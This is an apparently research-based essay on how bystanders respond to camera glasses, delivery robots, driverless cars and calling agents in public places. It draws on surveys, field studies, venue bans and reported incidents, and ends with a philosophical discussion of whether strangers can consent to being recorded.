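Google announced Glass in April 2012, and some bars banned it before it officially went on sale. Gizmodo looked for a case of a wearer being punched in the face, which many people now remember happening, and could not find one. It did find two physical incidents, both in San Francisco in 2014. In a bar, a man pulled the device off a technology writer's face after she started filming people who insulted her. By one account, the only punch that night came from a friend of the wearer. A couple of months later, a woman took Glass off a reporter's face as he walked home, then smashed it.

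In both incidents, people reacted as much to who the wearers seemed to be as to the camera. Many people in San Francisco were angry at technology workers at the time. A woman in the bar told the writer "You're killing the city", and the reporter was coming from a protest against a Google executive. Glass also strained the eyes and had a very short battery life, so it may have failed for reasons other than bystanders' objections.

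The Ray-Ban Meta went on sale in October 2023. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes the glasses with Meta, reported in *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) that it had sold 2 million pairs since the launch. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reported sales of more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025 alone, across all its brands. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* puts the total at about 9 million, or roughly one pair for every 900 people in the world.

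These figures cover only buyers and don't show how many pairs people wear in public. Surveys of demand leave out bystanders too. YouGov (2025) asked 7,972 British adults how interested they were in buying smart glasses, but described the glasses as a way to see directions, read messages and make calls, without mentioning a camera.

Usage figures are also hard to trust. Forrester's *Meta Connect 2025* (2025) reports that 17% of online American adults said they had used smart glasses, up from 4% in 2024. That would be around 40 million people, several times the number of pairs EssilorLuxottica had sold worldwide. Many of them must have tried on someone else's pair, used another make or misunderstood the question.

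As sales of camera glasses grow, a crowd is more likely to include someone wearing them. If 1% of people wore them, scattered at random, the chance of at least one wearer would be about 10% in a group of ten and about 45% in a carriage of 60. Most of the experiments and field studies showed people one known device, but if sales keep growing, passengers in a full carriage will more often share it with a camera without knowing whose glasses contain it. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), a Security.org survey found that only 20% of American adults were very confident that they could recognise camera glasses, while 72% worried about wearables secretly recording them in public.

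### A recorder that summarises the day

Camera glasses mostly record when the wearer tells them to. The Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025, automatically saves short clips when it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. Generative AI turns the clips into a summary of the day and adds them to an archive that the wearer can search with questions in ordinary language.

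Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied how the public made sense of the Looki in *Black Mirror?*, using 5,053 comments from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu. The comments dated from August to December 2025; 2,711 were in English and 2,342 in Chinese. The researchers removed posts from the company's own accounts. Software then grouped the comments in each language by topic, one researcher read and coded a sample from every group, and two others reviewed the coding.

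Commenters in both languages compared the camera to dystopian fiction, including the television series in the paper's title. Others saw good uses for it, such as helping people with dementia, or thought of it as a body-worn dashcam that would provide evidence of a crime. Some asked whether it was legal to record people in public without consent. Others thought privacy was already lost, and one wrote that "we gave up privacy years ago". Many asked about the price, the battery and where the data went.

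The comments also differed by language. English-language commenters imagined using the archive against partners, friends or colleagues who deny what they said, and feared that a hacker or thief would obtain it. Chinese-language commenters wrote more about employers watching workers, government records and a technology that nobody could stop. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to culture. However, the comments came from different platforms and responded to different posts, which could explain some of it.

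According to Ma and colleagues, people found it new that software might summarise events, infer intentions and keep everyday interactions available for later review. Most of the comments they quote are about later review. One person wrote, "The amount of arguments I could win". None of the quoted comments mentions that a summary could be wrong, although a mistake could do the most harm to a person who appears in the summary and never sees it.

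This worry about evidence applies mainly to people who know the wearer, because a stranger on a station platform is unlikely to come up in a later argument about who said what. For strangers, the more important change may be that the wearer no longer decides when to record. The café customers in Seattle judged the risk by looking at the wearer, and one planned to speak to him if it bothered her. A Looki wearer may not know whether the camera has just saved a clip, so asking the wearer would tell a stranger less.

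The study can't show how common these views are, because it gives no counts for the themes. The commenters were also reacting to posts about one product, and probably few of them had ever been near it. People who comment also tend to have stronger feelings than those who don't.

### Wearers under suspicion

Online criticism of Meta's glasses grew in the summer of 2026, after Meta released a cheaper range and the press reported on an unreleased face-recognition feature. People began calling the glasses "pervert glasses". Much of the anger was about men who film themselves approaching women and post the videos. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes a University of Sydney study of more than 350 such videos. The researchers classed behaviour in 60% of them as potentially harassing, and found that the severity of the harassment was related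 to how covert the device appeared.

Those percentages describe one genre of video, so little can be inferred from them about the average wearer. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* reports that Instagram banned footage of strangers being harassed. Almost a month later, 404 Media still easily found pages of it. Some of the women in the videos seemed unaware of the camera, while others repeatedly told the man to stop and he kept recording.

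The backlash has made some well-meaning owners more cautious. For *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, Engadget spoke in July 2026 to five people who had once been enthusiastic about the glasses. A travel host had stopped wearing hers and called them "a fancy paper weight". A videographer had never worn his outside his home because he feared looking like a creep. Another man was hesitating over buying a pair and planned to carry ordinary glasses as a backup. A photographer had not changed when he wore his but had turned off cloud uploads.

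The fifth, a creator named Martino Wong, said he had become more careful "especially in more crowded environments", where he sometimes folds the glasses and hangs them on his shirt to show he is not using them. This is only one wearer's remark, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation of the chance that someone in a crowd objects.

None of the five had met with hostility in person, but only three could have, because one had not worn the glasses outside and another did not own any. Three people are too few to show that hostility is rare. Even if 63% of all wearers had been challenged at some point, three wearers chosen at random would all report no trouble about 5% of the time (0.37^3). The interviews are better evidence that fear of disapproval can change behaviour even before anyone objects.

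In a Security.org survey of 103 smart glasses owners, just over half of those who record in public said they rarely or never tell people nearby. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) reports that 4% of all the owners surveyed always tell people, 7% often do, 31% sometimes do, 23% rarely do and 23% never do. The remaining 12% do not record in public. The sample is small, and the true rate of disclosure may be lower because owners have a reason to make themselves look considerate.

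### Rules at the door

Venues began restricting the glasses the same summer. *UK Pubs, Theatres, and Comic-Con Are Writing Meta's Glasses Out* (Kuo, 2026) reports that Wetherspoons, a large British pub chain, confirmed that the Ray-Ban Meta breaches its no-filming code. The private club Soho House and the theatre company ATG said they would ask members and audiences to take the glasses off. The restaurateur Jeremy King banned them from his dining rooms. Even the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned them, with no exceptions for prescription lenses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026).

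*Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts in July. Courts in England and Wales followed in August. The list of restricted places was still growing in November, according to *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026).

Not every ban shows that bystanders objected to the devices. Courts in England and Wales already restricted photography, and Wetherspoons and Soho House were applying their existing rules against filming. Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) reports that British cinema operators cited film piracy as well as privacy. Constantin's *Meta smart glasses* (2026) dates the cinema rule to 2014 and argues that the reasons of cinemas, American schools and the US immigration agency ICE have nothing in common.

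The pattern fits contextual integrity. Theatres and some bars are among the places that now restrict camera glasses, and the café customers in Seattle did not want them there in 2013. A pub's no-filming code applies whether the pub is quiet or packed, and none of the reasons that these venues gave depends on how full they are.

A ban also lets bystanders object without speaking to the wearer themselves. In a crowded pub with no rule, each customer can leave it to someone else to speak to the wearer. If the pub has a ban, a customer can ask the staff to enforce it. Complaints could therefore rise even if nobody has become less tolerant. A busy pavement has no staff, so bystanders there still have to rely on each other to speak up.

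### The Boston Common case

*Officers Arrest Suspect for Recording Children Using Camera Sunglasses* (Boston Police Department, 2026) gives the fullest account of a case in which bystanders reported someone to the police. At about 1 p.m. on Friday 14 August, officers went to the Frog Pond, a children's play area on Boston Common. Several witnesses told them that a man had been recording children with camera sunglasses and a phone. Others said he had filmed a family changing their children behind a towel, then followed the family when they moved away.

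Witnesses confronted the man. According to the police, he took off the sunglasses and tried to break them with his hands. He told officers that a group had pulled them off his face and assaulted him.

The man, a 60-year-old registered sex offender, pleaded not guilty to photographing the intimate parts of a child, and a judge set bail at $250,000 (Boston 25 News, *Sex offender accused of secretly recording kids at Boston's Frog Pond*). In September he faced 69 more charges (CBS News, *Convicted sex offender accused of photographing children at Boston Common Frog Pond*, 2026). He denied those too (SmarterArticles, *Smart Glasses Film Strangers*, 2026), and no court has found the allegations proved.

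If the witnesses are right, the family first tried to avoid the camera, as most respondents in the Chinese survey said they would. This failed because the wearer could follow them. The family had left by the time officers looked for them, so at least some of the witnesses who stayed had no child in the alleged footage. Diffusion of responsibility would lead each of them to wait for somebody else to act, but the outcome looks more like the street conflicts on surveillance video, in which somebody usually stepped in.

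The incident is less informative about ordinary filming, because the witnesses believed that children were in danger, and most people would act on that belief without encouragement. The man had allegedly also used a phone, which may have given him away. A wearer who sat on a bench and quietly filmed the whole playground might have attracted no attention.

### Confrontations in busy and quiet places

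News reports rarely mention how crowded a place was, but a few cases give some idea of who else was there. Besides the incidents already described, Gizmodo mentions a video from Pacific Beach in San Diego in which a man grabs at an influencer's Meta glasses. An earlier Gizmodo article describes a warning that a San Francisco university sent to its whole campus. WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl's bedroom, police say* (2026) covers alleged filming at a house in Milton, Georgia.

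| Incident | Who else was there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco bar, 2014 | Other customers | Several people objected; a man reportedly pulled off the device |
| San Francisco street, 2014 | Not reported | A woman took the device and smashed it |
| Pacific Beach, San Diego | Not reported | A man grabbed at the glasses and got the wearer to leave, mostly by talking |
| San Francisco university campus | Students; numbers not reported | The university warned the campus about a man filming women |
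| Boston Common, 2026 (alleged) | Several witnesses | Witnesses confronted the man |
| House in Milton, 2026 (alleged) | No crowd | Police investigated |

These incidents do not show whether crowding makes people less tolerant, because no report gives how many people saw the camera in a busy place and did not object. Several people objected in some incidents, but a busy place also has more people who could object.

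The selection also favours conflict, because journalists write about a smashed device or an arrest, and seldom about a train journey where somebody wore camera glasses and nothing happened. Confrontations in busy places are probably more likely to become news than those on empty streets, because a crowd contains more people who might film an argument, call the police or talk to a reporter.

News reports show that confrontations happen, but they are of little use for estimating how often. If one in every thousand of the 9 million pairs led to a confrontation each year, there would be 9,000 confrontations a year, and the press might report only a handful. A much lower rate could produce the same number of reports.

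When filming is covert, the bystander objects too late. Anyone watching the encounter would see her calm and might mistake it for tolerance. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026), a woman said of the recording, "I had no say". YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) reports that police and prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States have opened cases against men accused of secret filming.

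Even people who notice may have reasons to keep quiet. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) objected that relying on the recording light means the person in front of the glasses has to speak up, and asked what happens if that is unsafe or feels too awkward. The column is opinion, not measurement, but it adds fear to the reasons for silence that the field studies found. Fear may also depend on the crowd, since a woman alone with a wearer on a late train has more reason to stay silent than one with forty other passengers around her.

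### Whether people get used to the glasses

Some people expect the backlash to fade as the glasses spread. They argue that a new device attracts stares because it is rare, and that bystanders unfamiliar with it assume the worst. Once bystanders have friends who use the glasses for music and phone calls, they will stop wondering about every wearer. Wearers will develop manners for using the glasses, and people will stop noticing the device.

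Camera phones are the best example. They were once a novelty, and now almost everyone in a crowd carries one. Few people mind a stranger holding up a phone at a concert, even with dozens of faces in the shot. The field studies slightly support the comparison. Some café customers in Seattle already likened the glasses to phones, and the students in Exeter drew less reaction than those in Indiana.

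But people got used to phones under conditions that don't hold for camera glasses. Gene Kang, a lawyer whom Hong interviewed, pointed out that people know what is happening when someone holds a phone up to their face. They can turn away or complain, and if they do neither, one might argue that they agreed. Bystanders have had thousands of chances to learn to tell when someone is filming with a phone and when they are reading a message. Someone wearing camera glasses looks the same whether they are filming or reading.

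Bystanders who haven't noticed a device, or who are resigned to it, can appear habituated to it. Someone who has never noticed a pair of camera glasses has had no chance to get used to being filmed by them, and the commenters who had given up on their privacy may still have minded losing it.

Criticism of the glasses grew after the record sales of 2025, which counts against a simple version of the argument, that familiarity steadily reduces concern. More glasses meant more misuse and more videos of it, and the publicity taught people what to look for. Hong reports that an app that warns of nearby Meta glasses had more than 100,000 downloads by August 2026. At least some bystanders were paying the glasses closer attention than before.

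A year of negative headlines doesn't rule out that people are slowly getting used to AI glasses. Reports of harassment, of contractors viewing intimate footage and of face recognition all came out within months of each other, and concern might have fallen without them. The loudest critics online may also have little in common with commuters, who may be getting used to the glasses without posting about it.

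Still, the device people are supposed to get used to keeps changing. A bystander may come to accept glasses that take holiday pictures, then learn that an update lets them recognise faces. Phones changed too, but a person still had to point one at somebody. The Chinese survey gives habituation limited support at best, since bystanders who knew the glasses better were either just as concerned or only somewhat less concerned.

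Polls from 2014 and 2026 can't show whether concern has grown, because they measured different things. In 2014, according to Gizmodo, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans thought it would be bad if people were fed information through implants or devices like Glass. The 72% in the 2026 survey were worried about secret recording. A person could easily welcome a display for their own use and still worry about being secretly recorded by someone else.

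A fair test of whether people get used to being recorded would ask bystanders the same questions every year, in cities where many people wear the glasses and in cities where few do. It would ask whether they minded the glasses, whether they had noticed a pair recently, and what they thought the glasses could do. If people do get used to being recorded, concern should fall fastest in the cities with the most wearers, and it should fall among people who can recognise the glasses and know what they do. If concern fell only among people who can't tell them from ordinary spectacles, that would mean the cameras had become harder to see.

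## Robots, driverless cars and software agents among strangers

Bystanders can watch, avoid or speak to a person wearing camera glasses, but a delivery robot, driverless car or software agent usually has nobody beside it who is responsible for what it does. Besides recording, a robot takes up room on the pavement, and an agent that makes phone calls takes up the time of whoever answers. The most useful evidence comes from researchers who followed delivery robots through streets in Britain, the United States and South Korea.

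### Accepting a machine that somebody else uses

In *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a workshop proposal, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and other robot researchers called bystanders "incidentally copresent persons", meaning people who happen to be near a robot without seeking contact with it. They argued that research on human–robot interaction had concentrated on laboratory studies and often overlooked this group.

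Most people who meet a delivery robot have not ordered anything. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, argued that standard models of technology acceptance cannot explain these encounters, which people neither planned nor asked for. They proposed measuring existence acceptance instead. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, describe this as passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space.

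Existence acceptance concerns a machine's presence, whereas social acceptability concerns how someone uses it. Bystanders may see no user to judge. Questions about existence acceptance can also leave out the setting. Zeng and colleagues asked people whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. Someone could answer "completely" and still resent meeting one at a station exit during rush hour.

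In an online survey, 345 people in Germany and Japan saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and read about an encounter with it. Acceptance of the robot's presence ("existence acceptance") averaged 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that individual answers in each country typically varied by more than a point. In the researchers' model, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects on acceptance in both countries. Usefulness had a direct effect only among German respondents, and fear only among Japanese respondents.

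Zeng and colleagues tried to infer causes from answers that people gave at one time. Their model also assumed that acceptance came last in the causal chain, so they could not have found that accepting a robot leads people to trust it. None of the survey's 21 measures was specifically about recording. The high scores therefore show goodwill towards a cleaning robot from people who may not have thought about its cameras.

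### What people do when a robot comes towards them

Most people make way for delivery robots without seeming to think about it. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) is based on about 12 hours of video of knee-high robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Passers-by rarely paid the robots much attention, but two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a robot through, and another person twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way.

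People working on the street did more to make way for the robot. A window cleaner stopped work to clear a path, and when the robot slowed down instead of passing, the cleaner told it to hurry up and nudged it with a foot. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited until the robot had gone by before putting down a traffic cone. Pelikan and colleagues object to calling such people "incidental", because the encounter is incidental only to the robot's designer, whereas it interrupted the window cleaner's work.

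Pelikan and colleagues call these adjustments accommodation work. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes them as a recurring observation in research on public robots, even though companies present the machines as autonomous. Pelikan and colleagues add that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". A bystander who says nothing to a wearer of camera glasses could have spoken, but one who steps out of the path of a 35-kilogram machine has little choice. A high rate of yielding is therefore even weaker evidence of approval than silence is.

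Helping is better evidence of goodwill, because people are free to walk past a stuck robot. For *Robots Among Us* (2022), students working with Alexander observed delivery robots in San José, California, for 12 hours. Whenever a robot got stuck or tipped over, a bystander set it going again. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) covers 25 hours of robot operation in Pittsburgh, where a woman lifted a robot out of a crack, spoke to it softly and patted it before walking on. Others only watched. A woman who had seen a robot repeatedly fail to get past a vacuum hose laughed that somebody must be missing a delivery, and a man walking his dog photographed another robot that was stuck.

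People also got in the robots' way, mostly out of curiosity. Two boys in Pittsburgh pushed a stationary robot about two feet, then stood in front of a second one. A woman with two barking dogs moved into the road to keep them away from a robot, creating a hazard for a cyclist, who had to swerve around her and may not have noticed the robot. She was not hostile to the robot and even wondered aloud what it was delivering.

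Open hostility was less common. During the Pittsburgh pilot, residents and the operator reported 17 incidents involving outsiders over about six months, including seven people kicking a robot and three flipping one over or throwing one into a large rubbish bin. Other incidents may have gone unreported. The students in San José saw no vandalism, but they watched for only 12 hours. At the rate reported in Pittsburgh, an observer would see about one incident every 60 hours, assuming the incidents were spread evenly over six months of eight-hour weekdays, or roughly 1,000 hours.

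The results from the two American cities are not fully independent, because both pilots used robots from the same company, Kiwibot, and belonged to a four-city programme supported by the Knight Foundation (Streetsblog, 2022). Kiwibot's robots have a screen that shows eyes and hearts, which may have encouraged people to treat them kindly.

### Competing for room in a crowd

Unlike a pair of glasses, a robot takes up floor space. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. The robots in one district measured 73 by 55 centimetres, or about 0.4 square metres, so each took up as much floor as one person has in a lift with 2.5 people per square metre.

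A robot also needs to keep some distance from people for them to feel comfortable. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, drove a robot past 32 volunteers, one at a time, in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The volunteers believed that the robot was steering itself. Their comfort rose sharply as the closest distance increased to around half a metre, then levelled off. They were also less comfortable when the robot moved faster. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 4.04 at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, and 3.56 at twice that speed.

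A robot 55 centimetres wide needs a gap of 1.55 metres to stay half a metre from people on both sides. If people spread out evenly, gaps that wide disappear at about 0.4 people per square metre, even without allowing for the width of their bodies. That is a sixth of the density in the full lift. A robot on a moderately busy pavement must therefore come uncomfortably close to people, wait, or get them to move.

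The volunteers were mostly young, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots, so the half-metre figure may be too low for other people. There was also nobody else in the hallway. A commuter already brushing against strangers might not mind a robot at 40 centimetres, or might find it too much to tolerate.

Several field studies, including those in San José and Seoul, compared busier and quieter conditions. In another, *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded 25 encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood, California, and counted the pedestrians passing per minute.

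| Comparison | Quieter | Busier | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San José: city centre and shopping mall | Taking pictures was the most common reaction, then getting in the robot's way | The same two reactions, in the same order | More families with small children in the mall; no fixed routes there |
| West Hollywood: under 3 and over 8 people a minute | 70% passed without a substantial change of path | 30% stopped or went more than 3 metres out of their way | Busier pavements had more people to avoid as well as the robot |
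| Seoul: outer district and central district | People often stopped to watch | Near-collisions; almost nobody stopped or showed interest | Walking pace, the robots and the people who use the area |
| Seoul: quieter hours and the lunch rush | Robots ran smoothly, and a shopkeeper praised one | Robots often stopped and honked, and people going to lunch called them a nuisance | Hurry, hunger and who was on the street |

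The students in San José tallied events without counting everyone who passed, so their result doesn't establish that crowding made no difference. Almost 40% of the events came from the mall, where they spent three of the 12 hours. That is about twice as many events per hour as in the city centre. If more than twice as many people per hour passed the robots in the mall, each person there was less likely to react.

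The West Hollywood percentages are hard to compare. In quiet conditions, 70% of people passed without a substantial change, which implies that the other 30% did change their path or pace. The figure for busy conditions is also 30%, but it describes a different reaction. Only two of the 25 pedestrians went more than three metres out of their way in any conditions, and Marohn calls the sample too small for statistical significance. People per minute also measures flow rather than density, so a pavement blocked by a motionless queue would count as quiet.

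The evidence from Seoul is more informative. Cheon and Shin spent a week in each district. The robots had been running for more than a year, so novelty does not explain the reactions. In the central district, which about 650,000 people use each day, pedestrians walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone. Many noticed the roughly knee-high robot only at the last moment.

Civil inattention predicts this for a crowd. But commuters have more practical reason to notice a moving device than a pair of glasses, because they may trip over a robot if they ignore it.

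Comparing times of day comes closest to holding the place constant while the crowd varies. Office workers heading to lunch found the robots in the way, but on the way back they tended to find them endearing, and some patted them and said, "Oh, it's here again!" If the pavement was about as full both times, hurry explains the change better than crowding does. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper was meant to introduce a research method, and they give no counts of people or reactions.

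A crowd can also make a robot work less well. Duboz, Mattas and colleagues (2025) found in *Encountering Automated Delivery Robots in Public Spaces* that pedestrians were positive about sharing space with delivery robots, but that crowds affected how well the robots could navigate. If a robot keeps stopping, it blocks more people, who then bunch up around it. Research on camera glasses would not predict this effect, because the glasses work the same way on a full street as on an empty one.

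The field studies suggest that people in a crowd show less interest in a robot and have more reason to find it a nuisance. They do not show that a crowd makes people mind the robot's cameras more. Someone who calls a robot an obstacle at lunchtime is complaining about where it is, and might say the same of an object without cameras.

### Robots and driverless cars as cameras

Delivery robots use cameras to navigate, and people suspect the robots of watching them too. In Pittsburgh, a house painter jokingly offered another painter $30 to urinate on a passing robot. The second painter, who thought all the robots had cameras, replied, "They're watching us, and they'll know if we touch it." The researchers treated this as a rumour, but believing it may have been enough to stop him.

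The San José study shows how much the method affects what people say about cameras. Students asked 82 people on the street what their first reaction to the robots was, how safe they felt and whether they would order from one. More than 90% were positive. In interviews of about half an hour with 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations, most people raised concerns about personal data, and the robots' cameras were the most common concern. One interviewee said it was "very scary to think about who has access to that".

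San José had forbidden the robots to record anything during the pilot, but Alexander thinks the worried interviewees probably did not know this. Bystanders also wrongly assume that headsets are recording. With a robot they find cute, people may instead fail to suspect recording that is taking place. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used delivery robots to measure pedestrian movement, crowding, and the width and surface of the pavement. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a pilot in Hoboken that aims to collect data on accessibility.

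Measuring how fast people walk does not require identifying them, and a city could use the results to widen a narrow pavement. But although passers-by can see that a robot is making a delivery, they cannot tell whether it uses images of them only to avoid collisions or also adds them to a dataset. A patrol robot's purpose would be easier to understand, since its job is to watch people, though people might object to it for the same reason.

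Driverless cars also need to detect the people around them, and a pedestrian cannot see whether a car stores what its cameras capture. The people interviewed in San José generally worried less about being hurt by delivery robots than by driverless passenger cars, mostly because the robots are small, slow and good at steering around people. Pelikan and colleagues link protests and direct action against robotaxis in San Francisco to designers neglecting the people who have to accommodate such machines. Such objections concern the use of the street as well as the cameras.

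A pedestrian is usually in view of a passing car for only a few seconds. Commuters in Williamson and colleagues' study found such brief exposure easier to bear than being in view for a whole ride. But brief exposures add up across a fleet. If 1% of the cars in a city keep footage of the street, someone who passes 200 cars on a walk has about an 87% chance of passing at least one that does (1 − 0.99^200). This chance is the same however crowded the pavement is.

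Footage can reveal more about a bystander when one company owns all the cameras. If 50 people with camera glasses each film the same stranger once, the clips normally end up in 50 separate accounts, whereas a company whose 50 cars did the same could hold all the clips and combine them into a record of that person's movements. The police could also request the footage from that one company. Bystanders who are relaxed about a single car may feel differently about a fleet, so a study that shows people one vehicle could overstate their acceptance of being recorded by driverless cars.

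### Agents that listen or make calls

Software agents take up no space, so they have no direct equivalent of a robot's effect on a crowded pavement. A note-taking agent on someone's phone resembles an always-on recorder, and people at the next table in a café may have no sign that it is running. In an online meeting, a note-taker that appears in the list of participants is easier to notice than camera glasses, although it may not be obvious who turned it on.

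In the research on glasses, the closest evidence on AI note-takers is the meeting scene in the Chinese survey, where bystanders were unusually willing to let the recording continue. That result should apply only partly to note-takers, because the reason for recording is the same but an agent can also summarise what people said and send the summary to those who were absent. Silence in a meeting may also reflect people's position at work more than their opinion of the recording.

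Unlike a camera, an agent that phones strangers requires a response. The person who answers is more a participant than a bystander, even if they had no say in receiving the call, but the people around them may be bystanders. If a restaurant worker takes a call at the counter, the agent may pick up the voices of customers who do not know that a machine is on the line.

Crowding can still matter to such a call, because the agent takes up a worker's attention much as a robot takes up space. A worker in an empty restaurant may not mind spending two minutes answering a machine's questions about a booking, but when there is a queue at the counter, the same call delays everyone in it. The customer who sent the agent saves time, but the worker loses time, and so do the people waiting, who never deal with the agent.

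Shop staff in Seoul had a similar experience. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in the same two districts and interviews with people at 15 businesses that used the robots. The delivery platforms sent repeated alerts, and sometimes automated calls, when staff were slow to respond. One worker said of the alerts, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up." Another said it was easy to miss something during busy hours.

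These alerts came from a delivery system that the businesses had joined, not from a conversational agent making unsolicited calls. The workers also knew what the alerts were for, which a stranger answering a call may not. Still, they complained about interruption and pressure, which a questionnaire about whether a device looks awkward or raises privacy concerns would not have measured.

### No wearer to judge or ask

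Bystanders care what a device is for, whether or not someone is wearing it. Three women at a bus stop in Pittsburgh discussed whether a passing robot carried pizza and who owned it. A construction worker complained that a robot had gone up and down the street all day without making a delivery. The complaint may well have been accurate, since residents placed only nine orders during the pilot, while Kiwibot simulated 1,400 to create more encounters with pedestrians. A code on top of each robot led to an explanation on the city's website, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it.

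Robots also complicate what the research on glasses found about visibility and closeness. A robot is obvious on an empty pavement, but in a crowd other people's legs can hide it. In Seoul, people kept their distance from one another but freely touched the robots, fiddled with their antennas and opened the lids of parked ones. They evidently didn't mind being close to a robot when they chose to be. Jafari and colleagues' volunteers were less comfortable when a robot came close to them. Altman's idea that people want control over contact explains this difference better than Hall's fixed distances do.

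Bystanders are at a greater disadvantage when judging a robot's motives. The café customers in Seattle had looked at the wearer, but people in San José looked at the robot's screen, which displayed smiles and frowns, before stepping around it. A robot's smile isn't evidence of what it will do with a recording, because the company chose the same smile for every passer-by. People may do better to judge the company, if they can identify it.

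Bystanders also cannot ask a robot to stop as they could ask a person wearing a camera. One of the boys in Pittsburgh stood in front of a robot and said, "Can you hear me? Can you see me?" The robot had no way to answer, and a Kiwibot employee came over to the family only after a minute or two. The Seoul robots could play a message asking people to let them pass, but communication went one way. They sounded their horns or played the message only when a person was in the way, not for boxes, banners or dogs.

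In Seoul, human operators who could have answered bystanders' questions were often close by. They followed the robots with controllers, wearing casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They adjusted the robots' routes and speed, and hid in nearby buildings when customers came to collect their food. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Bystanders therefore had nobody to ask partly because the companies chose to disguise the operators, and uniforms would have shown people whom to ask.

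When a device has no wearer, an annoyed bystander may attack the device itself. Pulling glasses off a stranger's face is an attack on a person, who may fight back, while kicking a robot damages property at most, and there may be nobody present who cares. People could therefore attack robots more often than wearers, even if they dislike the robots less. If so, counting attacks would be a poor way to compare how well people tolerate the two.

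## What bystanders can consent to, and how they can refuse

Hardly anyone agrees to the presence of the people, robots or camera glasses they come across in public. One argument against putting AI systems among strangers is that people cannot consent to an AI's presence as they can to a person's. Whether that argument holds depends on what takes the place of consent between people, and whether an AI system can offer the same.

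### What valid consent needs

Consent makes it permissible to do things that would otherwise wrong a person, such as operating on them or borrowing their car. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) describes informed consent as authorisation given intentionally, with substantial understanding and without control by others. To consent to a device, a bystander must therefore know what it will do, have a real option to refuse, and give some sign of agreement.

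Silence can be a sign of consent, but only in special circumstances. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagined a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. Board members who say nothing have agreed, because they know that the chairman wants an answer, they have time to give one, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. A passenger near someone wearing camera glasses may not know that the glasses contain a camera. Even a passenger who does know has not been asked whether they object, and objecting means confronting a stranger.

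Staying in a place is also a poor sign of agreement if leaving is hard. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man does not accept a captain's authority by staying on a ship if others carried him aboard asleep and he would have to jump into the sea to leave. A commuter between stations is in a similar but much milder position, since they can't get off until the next stop. Someone who walks past a "filming in progress" sign into a café has more plausibly consented if there are other cafés on the street.

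Consent to one use of a camera also doesn't cover other uses. A passenger who lets a tourist take a picture has not agreed to a face search. O'Hagan and colleagues argue that privacy tools should let bystanders consent to each activity rather than to the camera as a whole, partly because augmented-reality headsets need their cameras on all the time to track their own position. A bystander who could only say yes or no to the camera would have to permit everything or make the headset useless. However, bystanders can't see which activity the camera is being used for.

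### Nobody asks leave to stand in a square

Every ticket holder has the same right to board a train carriage, so people don't ask the strangers inside for permission. Passengers put up with one another because most follow the same unwritten rules about staring, touching and listening in. Consent matters only when someone wants to do more than be present, such as interview a passenger or take a portrait.

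Lack of consent alone therefore doesn't make an AI system worse than a person, since people don't consent to each other's presence either. A better argument is that human presence is tolerable without consent because bystanders have certain protections against other people. They can usually see who is watching them and ask that person to stop. The watcher soon forgets most of what they saw, and others can hold them to account. An AI system may offer none of these protections, though that is usually because of how a company designed it.

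A person has to look at someone to watch them, but a wide camera lens takes in a whole train carriage without showing whose face the software is examining. This is partly unavoidable, because software that can process sixty faces at once has no single target. But companies chose to put cameras in ordinary-looking glasses, and they could have added a shutter that visibly closes. The philosopher Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that secret watching wrongs people because it deceives them about the situation they are acting in. On that view, disguising a camera is objectionable even if the wearer deletes the footage.

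Designers also decide whether a bystander can ask a device to stop. The delivery robots in Seoul could not answer people, but software can now recognize speech well enough for a robot to obey a spoken request not to keep footage. A robot that steers by camera must keep its camera on while it moves, and pranksters would probably abuse any command that made it stand still, but it could still discard the footage.

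Unlike a witness, who cannot choose to forget a face, a device can delete an image as soon as it has used it. But bystanders cannot check that it has done so. Inspections by an outside body could give them some assurance, although not at the moment when they are deciding whether to object.

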